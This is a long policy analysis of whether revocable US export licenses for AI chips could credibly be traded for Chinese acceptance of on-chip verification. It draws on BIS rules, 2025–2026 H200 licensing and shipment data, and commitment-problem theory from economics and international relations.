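# Revocable Chip Export Licenses and the Credibility of Offers to Trade Chip Access for Verification

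## What would the offer exchange, and how can a chip export license be taken back?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the parallel computation that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sells several, including the H20, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. States restrict sales of these chips because they have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a license before shipping the more capable ones to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that grants or denies these licenses, calls advanced chips critical for military advantage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies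 can get for any frontier AI, civilian or military.

An export license allows a named exporter to ship a stated quantity of controlled goods to a named buyer, on conditions. Since Washington decides who gets licenses, it could in principle trade them for verification. The United States would permit chip sales, and in return the buyer's state (China, in the most important case) would accept checks on the chips or on its AI activity, giving Washington information it cannot easily get otherwise. But Washington can allow these sales, ban them and allow them again largely by executive decision, so Beijing would have to judge how far it could rely on a promise of licenses.

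Such an offer has value only while the buyer cannot get comparable chips elsewhere, and for now the supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines (ASML), while TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, so a chip can require a US license even if it never enters the United States. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it rewrote the chip controls in November 2026, according to National Law Review (2026).

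### What the buyer would let others check

In the narrow version of the bargain, outsiders would check only the chips that the United States has sold. In the broad version, they would check all of the buyer's AI work, including work on chips from factories in its own country. The narrow version is much easier to carry out, but the supplier would learn nothing about what happens on other hardware.

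On-chip verification means functions in or attached to a chip that let an outside party check facts about it. Location is the easiest fact to check. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts the precision at tens to hundreds of kilometers. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a bill that would require chip security measures, claims about 50 miles from a software update alone. Either level of precision can distinguish Shanghai from Singapore, but not two data centers in the same city. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term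 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method's effectiveness as high and its intrusiveness as low. They class it as novel because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, and note that it shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Counting chips is harder. A chip identifies itself when it answers a challenge, so the answers give a count of the chips that are switched on, but they don't distinguish an unplugged chip from a smuggled one. Inspectors can read serial numbers on site, but the records BIS already holds show cumulative shipments, not what is in a given building today. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme in which dummy servers, relabeled with serial-number stickers, stood in for machines that had already gone illegally to China. Avellar and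 Grunewald conclude from this that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs. They also propose requiring buyers to send back particular chips at short notice, which is an easy way to find out whether a buyer still has them.

The least settled question is what the chips compute. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a proposed "guarantee processor" on the same device as the accelerator. It would produce verifiable claims about the accelerator's work, such as how much computation a training run used, or which safety tests the developer ran and when. They accept that it could not detect malice, because a search for software flaws involves the same computation whether a defender or an attacker runs it. Researchers at Oxford judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that checks on data-center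 AI development could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One such scheme would need purpose-built hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. The methods available within about a year are cruder. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers allot to their customers. An offer made today could therefore provide decent assurance about where chips are, some about how many there are, and little about what they do.

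Even the first of these would be new. Existing export controls rest on the assumption that someone can confirm the end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls themselves provide no way to do either. So the supplier has a reason to want the bargain, whatever its chances.

### Who has proposed the trade

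No government appears to have formally made this offer, and authors who propose something close to it tend to leave out one half.

The idea that secure chips should face lighter controls goes back at least to 2024, when Kulp and colleagues at RAND described hardware mechanisms as a way to exempt chips from export restrictions, and Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security made a related case for on-chip governance. The closest proposal since then to a direct trade of access for verification is rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from 2025. At the time, a license exception allowed small orders, up to about 1,700 chips, to be exported without a license. The proposal would lower that allowance for countries suspected of being smuggling routes, then restore it for chips with a "High Security" certificate. Certified chips would need functions such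 as location checks, or metering that detects violations without exposing the user's data. The proposal covers middle-tier countries, not China.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar point from the buyer's side. They expect that many firms in countries that US controls cover only because of the smuggling risk would be glad to prove that they are keeping to their license conditions, if the hardware let them. Here too, the willing buyers are in third countries, not in the rival country.

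Proposals that do include China are mostly treaties, in which chips play a different role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the scale of AI training, track chips and verify their use. They would keep access to current AI applications, which is not a promise of chip supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists, among many options, a common export-control regime in which an international authority issues the licenses. That would matter a good deal here because no single government would hold the power to withdraw them.

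Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this sort. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification, and three include export controls on AI chips. Their comparison has no category for guaranteeing supply to a state that complies. They focus on enforcement, so a treaty text might contain such a guarantee that doesn't appear in their count. Still, the rest of the literature also gives much more attention to the threat of withholding chips from outsiders than to the assurance owed to members. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, proposes chips that report their location and would urge China to guard its own stock because both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. Some who favor sales to China would set different terms. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* would cap the number of exported chips and tie their quality to what Chinese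 factories can already make.

Governments have also kept chip access and verification apart. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended both location verification for advanced chips and continued denial of those chips to adversaries, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). In December 2025, the President announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025). The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, but experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for notifying each other of incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's aims for the next round, listed in Mint's *Trump's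 Treasury Secretary*, covered misunderstandings, testing practices, human control and an alert channel, but not chips in return for verification.

### How Washington can withdraw access

Aarne and Petrie observe that verification works only if a buyer faces a penalty for not complying, and their first example of a penalty is a halt to further chip sales. The supplier therefore needs some power to withdraw access. American law provides that power in several ways, and very little of it depends on whether the buyer has done anything wrong.

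The quickest method is to act on the license itself. Its terms are in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, Part 750 of the export regulations. The exporter, not the foreign buyer, holds the license. It covers a fixed quantity and dollar value and normally lasts four years, though BIS can approve longer periods case by case, such as for a multi-year project. BIS can attach conditions, which the exporter must communicate to the buyer, and a duty to accept verification would most naturally be one of them. License conditions lapse once the goods can be exported without a license, so an administration that removed the license requirement would also release the buyer from verification.

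Section 750.8 lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any license, in whole or in part, "without notice." BIS can stop a shipment at any stage. If the goods have already left, it can order their return or have them unloaded at a port along the way.

License applicants get more procedural protection than license holders. BIS must write to an applicant within five days of deciding to deny a license, give the legal basis and say what changes might alter the outcome. The applicant has 20 days to respond and, once the denial is final, 45 days to appeal. Section 750.8, which covers revocation, sets out no comparable steps for a company that already has a license and may have built a business on it. Granting a license is also slower than revoking one. An application can take 90 days or more, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review it, and a disagreement among them can go through a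 series of committees to the President, while the text on revocation requires none of these steps.

Until March 2011, section 750.8 provided for revocation when BIS knew that someone had broken the regulations or was about to. BIS then deleted that clause, explaining in the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) that the government must also be able to stop licensed transactions in which it may later acquire an interest, "including a foreign policy interest." BIS called this a clarification that brought licenses into line with license exceptions, so it may have believed that it already had this power. For a buyer, though, the change is large. The old text came close to conditional revocation, where the supplier withdraws access only after it has established a defined breach, while the current text allows discretionary revocation, for any reason the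 supplier chooses. The deletion took effect on March 2, 2011, five days before its publication, and BIS invited no comments.

A second instrument works on goods that need no license. BIS can send a single company an "is informed" letter, named after the phrase in the regulations, telling it that certain items now require a license because of the risk of a forbidden use or diversion. Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to fit under the limits for China, came under a license requirement this way in April 2025. Washington might try to make an access-for-verification offer look firmer by exempting a chip model from control altogether, but one letter to the manufacturer would be enough to undo the exemption.

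The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies to which exporters may ship controlled goods only with a license. An interagency committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so getting off the list is harder than getting on. Many names can be added at a time, with immediate effect. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records that BIS announced 140 additions on December 2, 2024, together with new chip rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, another law firm's note, gives December 2 as the effective date and December 5 as the publication date. If Washington had promised chips to China in general, it could list the one cloud company that runs the verified data centers and still claim to be keeping its promise.

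Validated end-user status is a standing approval that lets a vetted foreign facility receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment. BIS can also end this status, and it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) alongside a rule that removed participants from the program. A version for data centers came closer to trading chip access for verification than anything else US law has contained, though it bound individual operators and not their governments. According to Avellar and Grunewald, operators had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, and in exchange they had a smoother route to advanced chips. In November 2026, according to National Law Review, BIS abolished the data-center version and left the general program in place. The rule took effect the day it was published.

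### Why courts and public comment offer little protection

That leaves new regulations, the slowest instrument, though they move very fast by the standards of other agencies. In most fields, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an American agency to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them, and lets a company harmed by the final rule ask a federal court to strike it down as arbitrary. Export controls are largely exempt. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It exempts the functions that the government exercises under that act from the sections on rulemaking and hearings (553 to 559 of title 5) and on judicial review (701 to 706). The exceptions are civil penalties and the rules against foreign boycotts, where a hearing is still required.

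Congress's one safeguard is that the President must notify one committee in each chamber before he amends the export regulations, and give his reasons. The section gives neither committee a vote.

The older export statute had the same exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that it also declared Congress's intent that, as far as practicable, new controls should be published in draft with a meaningful chance to comment. Section 4821 has no such statement. Even under the old text, ACUS, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, described licensing decisions as "final and unreviewable." A litigant could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but those grounds are narrow. A foreign government that had accepted inspectors in return for chips would be in an even weaker position, because the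 exporter holds the license and may prefer to stay on good terms with the agency that issues its next one.

### A rule that reaches chips already installed

One might think that delivered chips, at least, are safe. A rule of November 2026 shows that this is only partly true.

For years Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centers outside China that ran on chips they were not allowed to import. BIS moved to close this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it was in force on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. So a promise from the Commerce Department would not necessarily bind the people who decide.

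The new section 744.24 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the center gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate this measure of computing capacity by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. The same limit applies to access by companies based in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo.

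The rule's clause on changes of use bears on any promise of access. Suppose that a Malaysian operator lawfully buys 5,000 chips, serves local customers for a year and then signs a large Chinese client. The chips have not moved, but the operator now needs authorization from BIS. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the current holder took no part in the original sale, and that the usual allowance for small amounts of American content in foreign-made goods does not help. Suppliers must warn their customers of all this in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centers that were already serving Chinese clients above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions." Shipments in transit when the rule took effect get a conditional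 30-day grace period. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments open to challenge.

The rule does not switch off any chips, so an operator who ignored it would still have working hardware. The pressure to comply comes from legal penalties and the threat of losing the next delivery. Inside China, where American investigators cannot freely enter, it would come almost entirely from the threat to the next delivery, unless the chips needed periodic unlocking from abroad. But a license requirement can now apply to the use of a chip that a buyer already owns, even if that use was lawful when the buyer placed the order. Nothing in section 4821 would prevent BIS from writing a similar rule for chips that China had bought under an access-for-verification deal.

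The table sets out the instruments roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Instrument | Who decides | Notice given | Effect on chips already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension or revocation of a license | BIS | None necessary | None once the buyer has them; BIS can turn back shipments on the way |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | The letter itself, to one company | The chips keep working; later transfers by that company may need a license |
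| Entity List | Interagency committee | None necessary; the December 2024 additions took effect three days before publication | The chips keep working; the listed firm needs licensed suppliers for more |
| End of validated end-user status | BIS, by rule | Whatever the rule allows; none for the data-center version in 2026 | The chips stay in place; further deliveries need other authorization |
| New regulation | BIS, with the White House and other departments | Advance notice to two congressional committees; comments can follow the date of effect | Can require a license for a new use, or for an existing service to continue |

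## How has chip access to China changed since 2022, and how has Beijing responded?

Washington tightened its controls on AI chips for China from 2022 to the spring of 2025, loosened them over the following year, and began to tighten them again in November 2026. Nvidia redesigned products to fit the rules and later stopped shipping some that it had licenses to sell. Beijing set its own import limits, which for much of 2026 kept out chips that Washington had approved. A promise of chip access from the American government could not bind Nvidia or Beijing.

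The table gives a selection of the changes.

| Date | Who acted | What changed | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington | BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Washington | BIS extends the controls to chips designed to fall just under the limits, and to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad | Tighter |
| After October 2023 | Nvidia | Designs the H20 to fit the limits | Looser |
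| January 2025 | Washington | The Biden administration issues a worldwide license requirement | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Washington | BIS requires a license for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Washington | The Trump administration declines to enforce the worldwide requirement | Looser, through data centers abroad |
| December 2025 | Washington | Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers | Looser |
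| January 2026 | Washington | BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case | Looser |
| July and August 2026 | Beijing | Officials reportedly offer firms limited H200 purchases; the first deliveries follow | Slightly looser |
| Early November 2026 | Beijing | Still withholds approval for large-scale H200 imports | Tight |
| November 16–19, 2026 | Washington | BIS restricts data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |
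| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia | Announces that it no longer ships licensed Hopper chips, the H200's generation, to China | Tighter |

### Thresholds, a letter and an unenforced rule

The October 2022 controls were the biggest shift in decades in American policy on technology exports to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. They required a license for chips above certain performance thresholds, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it, so chip designers had an incentive to build products that fell just below the thresholds. A year later BIS widened the rules to catch those products. It also extended them to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China, which made it harder for a Chinese firm to order through a foreign subsidiary.

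The H20 complied with the published thresholds, but the April 2025 letter restricted it anyway. A Chinese company that had relied on those thresholds to plan a data center around the H20 would have had no protection.

Access through data centers abroad had an even weaker basis. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed a worldwide license requirement. In May, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind and replace the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months Chinese companies and the data center operators they rented from relied on that announcement. Reuters reports that data center capacity grew quickly during this period in countries such as Singapore, and that Chinese companies could rent it. The replacement rule limited such rentals and added license requirements for five countries,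 including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American officials regard some of the five as transit points for smuggled chips.

### What the January 2026 rule allowed

The larger easing of export controls came in December 2025, when Trump said, after trade negotiations and a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It can still do things that Chinese chips cannot, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, describes it as useful for training models, especially with Nvidia's software.

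BIS put the decision into a rule that the Federal Register published on January 15, 2026. For the H200, the MI325X made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD, and similar chips, case-by-case review replaced the presumption of refusal. Financial Express lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50 percent of the quantity that goes to American customers for domestic use.
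- A third party must test the chips in the United States for performance and security.
- The Chinese buyer must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- Eligible H200s that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25 percent tariff.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shenzhen must first go to a laboratory in the United States for testing, and the tariff applies when it enters the United States. The tariff rate matches the 25 percent share of revenue that Trump had announced in December.

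The volume cap could shrink without a new decision by the US government. If BIS counts each chip model separately, selling a million H200s to American customers would allow sales of half a million to China. That allowance would fall as American customers move to newer chips, and Chinese buyers would have no breach to dispute and no official to appeal to.

The rule is a weak model for an access-for-verification offer. Most of its conditions protect American customers or raise money for the Treasury. Only the buyer checks impose requirements on the Chinese side, and they apply to companies, so the Chinese government commits to nothing. None of the five conditions involves inspecting a chip after delivery. Washington was selling the chips for money and market share, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversees BIS, defended the policy in those terms in January, saying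 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

The same official, Kessler, seems to have had considerable influence over the pace of H200 approvals. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that he had pressed staff to speed them up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, a buyer's access depended partly on one person's priorities, which his successor might not share.

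### What BIS approved

BIS does not normally publish who has applied for a license or what it decided. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release the applications for AI chips. The records cover December 2025 to May 11, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

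BIS approved about a quarter of what companies asked for. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German-language news aggregator page and so a weaker source, reports that the agency refused most of the rest, including applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Tencent, the owner of WeChat, received approval for 150,000 chips, split evenly between Nvidia and AMD. Alibaba got 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are now on a Defense Department list of alleged Chinese military companies. According to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), a review of the documents by the conservative site RedState, Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, before either of its suppliers applied. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026, within a few months after BIS approved their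 chips. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and there is no sign that BIS revoked any of these licenses because of it. But the listings would give anyone in Washington who later wanted to revoke the licenses a reason to do so.

Nvidia and AMD stood to make the sales, and the committee complained that they rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on firms that might be fronts for smuggling. BIS had little besides the companies' paperwork to judge by.

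The release created another risk for Chinese buyers. BIS would have kept their names and order sizes confidential, but a committee chairman made them public after deciding that secrecy was against the national interest. A company that agreed to report where its chips are, or what it runs on them, would have to consider whether Congress might publish that too.

### How many chips arrived

Suppliers shipped far fewer chips than the US had approved. According to RedState's reading of the records, they had shipped none of the approved chips by May 11. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that week that more buyers had licenses but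 deliveries were negligible. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent followed in August.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. One source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25. It did not say how much of that came from the H200, which is part of the Hopper family.

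The sales and stockpile figures are hard to reconcile. In late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial Chinese market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, and even at a third of it, fewer than 200,000. A single quarter of sales therefore cannot account for a stockpile of 600,000, and by Kessler's account hardly any chips had arrived before the quarter began. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the two sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The number that entered the mainland is probably in the tens of thousands, which fits well with "several" companies receiving 10,000 each.

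Chinese companies also obtained chips without permission. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had come in through intermediaries. *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian account of the same rules, values the technology in the alleged Super Micro scheme at about $2.5 billion, roughly what Nvidia sold to China legally in its latest quarter. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed this to sales by "our customers' customers' customer." Smuggling weakens an offer of legal access, but high prices on the unofficial market suggest that it falls far short of demand.

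### Beijing's import limits

US licenses allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China, but Chinese companies also needed Beijing's permission to import them. For most of 2026, Beijing did not grant that permission on any significant scale.

The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could receive permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. For inference, or running a finished model for users, Beijing wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese processors. The report put the possible total at fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number BIS had approved by May. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Nvidia confirmed part of this in August, when it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the Chinese government had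 restricted sales of some H200 products.

Later that month Beijing began admitting chips under case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. China had in effect built a licensing system that mirrored the American one, so an H200 shipment to China now needed approval from both governments.

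Chinese companies wanted more American hardware than their government had let them have. They paid three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, and more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans from sale to China. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing may not admit the cards.

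### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Huang, the industry's most vocal advocate for sales to China, resigned on November 12 after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which both companies deny. BIS issued its new rule on November 16. Within days, Nvidia formed a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would need to handle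 those issues "very carefully." Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong without import approval.

Any of these could explain the halt. If the cause was the chips piling up in Hong Kong, Nvidia was responding to Beijing, and shipments could resume once China opened its border. If the cause was US politics, Nvidia was withdrawing in anticipation of what Washington might do next, and the US government had cut off access without revoking any licenses. The timing slightly favors the political explanation, since Beijing had been restricting imports for months while Nvidia kept shipping. But any company with a growing stock of chips that its customers cannot collect will eventually stop sending more.

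Nvidia could afford to stop because the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. This is a problem for an access-for-verification offer, because an export license permits a company to sell but does not oblige it to. Washington could approve every application on time, as promised, and China could still receive no chips because the manufacturer had found better customers or feared the next congressional hearing. Nvidia has cut off a buyer ahead of the government before, when it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, about seventeen months before BIS blacklisted that company.

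WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, following lobbying by Trump. Huang told Congress in early December that banning all chip sales to China would push the country to expand its own industry. There appear to be no reports that the H200 shipments have restarted.

Nvidia cannot sell Blackwell chips to China because the Trump administration never agreed to its request. Mast said Huang still believes the company should be allowed to, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*. But two bills in Congress to tighten restrictions on chip exports have support in both parties. Democrats take control in January, and some have promised further hearings.

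### Does Beijing fear a cutoff or protect its own chipmakers?

Reuters attributes Beijing's limits to a reluctance to rely more on American technology. China's industry ministry and its main economic planning agency did not respond to Reuters' questions, so the motive has to be inferred from Beijing's behavior.

Beijing may be limiting imports of American chips because it expects Washington to cut off supply again and does not want Chinese AI companies to depend on them. Or it may want to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, in which case it would limit imports even from a supplier it trusted completely. If Beijing fears a cutoff, a more credible American promise would make the chips more valuable to it, and it might accept verification to get them. If it is protecting an industry, a more credible promise would change little, because Washington would be offering chips that Beijing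 already turns away.

The two motives overlap considerably. A government that expects to lose its supplier has a strong reason to build a domestic industry, and reserving customers for that industry is one way to do it. But some of the evidence is more relevant to one motive than the other.

The Hong Kong stockpile seems to count against a simple fear of cutoff. Those chips already exist and are a short drive from the border. Once they are in a data center in Shenzhen, Washington cannot easily get them back. A buyer who expects the shop to close usually stocks up. One reply is that what Beijing fears is the habit more than the lost delivery: engineers who spend three years on Nvidia's software will find it harder to move to Chinese chips when supply stops. That seems right to me as far as it goes

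## Why might a sincere promise of access not be believed?

Beijing can doubt an American president's promise of chips without thinking that he is lying. He may mean it when he signs but find a year later, once he has the inspectors' reports, that cutting off supply suits him better. Economists call this time inconsistency, where a promise that is best to make today is no longer best to keep later. If Beijing expects this, it will offer little verification in return, and the two sides can miss a deal that both wanted.

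### How a good plan turns into a bad choice

Kydland and Prescott (1977) give the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a paper on economic policy. They imagine a government that understands the economy and pursues a fixed goal that everyone shares. In each period it picks whatever policy is best at that moment, which they call discretion. They find that this government falls short of the shared goal, because people decide what to do now partly by guessing what the government will do later.

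A government planning in advance would take into account how its later policy affects earlier decisions. Once those decisions have been made, the government cannot change them, so it stops giving this effect any weight. In the two-period model, the condition for the best plan differs by one term from the condition for the policy the government actually follows. That term measures how second-period policy influences first-period behavior. The two policies are the same only if that influence is zero or makes no difference to the goal.

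A patent encourages invention by promising exclusive rights. Once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so a government that always made the best choice available at the time would cancel the patent. Inventors who foresaw this would stop inventing. An offer to trade chip access for verification has the same problem, with inspection in place of the invention and chip licenses in place of the patent. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were similarly holding back from new sources because they expected price controls. Supporters of a tax on the companies' "excessive" profits argued correctly that it would not affect past decisions, but companies deciding whether to develop the next oil field would expect to be taxed again.

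Threats can fail in the same way. A government that would prefer no houses on a flood plain may announce that it will never pay for dams there. People build anyway because they know the government will protect the houses once they are standing.

A promise can lack credibility even without bad faith. Kydland and Prescott argue against discretion, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil." Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that, surprisingly, the problem appears even in a society of identical households, which have no conflicting interests. In Kydland and Prescott's inflation example, a government that can choose its policy afresh each year ends up worse off, with higher inflation than one held to stable prices and no less unemployment. A chip supplier that can always revoke licenses may likewise end up with no verification.

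Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to adopt simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and to make the rules slow to change. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years, whereas BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect after three days.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that being able to bind oneself can be a source of strength in bargaining. One of his examples is a company's "right" to be sued, without which the company would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. BIS is in roughly the position of a company that cannot be sued, because Congress has exempted its licensing decisions from most judicial review.

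### Bargains with nobody to enforce them

The difficulty is greater between states because no court stands above them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which two sides cannot reach a deal they would both prefer because at least one would have an incentive to break it. In his commitment models, the states know each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, so the lack of trust comes from their situation rather than from ordinary suspicion. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes on the same theory, lists "time inconsistency" among the causes of war, which explicitly links the theory to Kydland and Prescott's.

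Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to leave each other alone. Meeting every day for years does not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

Fearon's historical case is closer to verification, because it concerns a small concession that would have made later demands harder to resist. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. A costly war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a believable promise of restraint may have contributed to it. A Chinese official asked to disclose where the country's chips are could reason as the Finns did.

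How large does the shift in power have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Add up what each side could secure on its own, by force or some other wasteful means, and subtract the sum from everything there is to share. What remains is the surplus from cooperating. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power will grow, from one period to the next, by more than that surplus. If war would destroy 20 percent of what two patient states are fighting over, for example, the declining state attacks when it expects its chance of victory to drop by more than 25 percentage points. (A drop of 25 points costs it a quarter of the remaining 80 percent, which equals the 20 percent that war destroys.)

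Powell also shows that the pace of concessions matters. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides can keep making small adjustments without fighting. If one concession produces a jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might, patient states can end up at war even when the jump is small. Reporting which city a chip is in probably changes the balance slightly. Opening a laboratory's training runs to inspection could change it a good deal, so Beijing has a reason to want a firmer promise for a bargain that includes such inspections than for one limited to location reporting.

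Some people think the stakes in AI are more like the gunslingers' than the Finns'. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence and claims that commitment problems significantly raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it. If a state could use a lead in AI to disable a rival permanently, the rival could not punish it for breaking a promise. The worked example below assumes that a cutoff hurts the buyer but leaves it able to respond.

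### Lies, changed circumstances and successors

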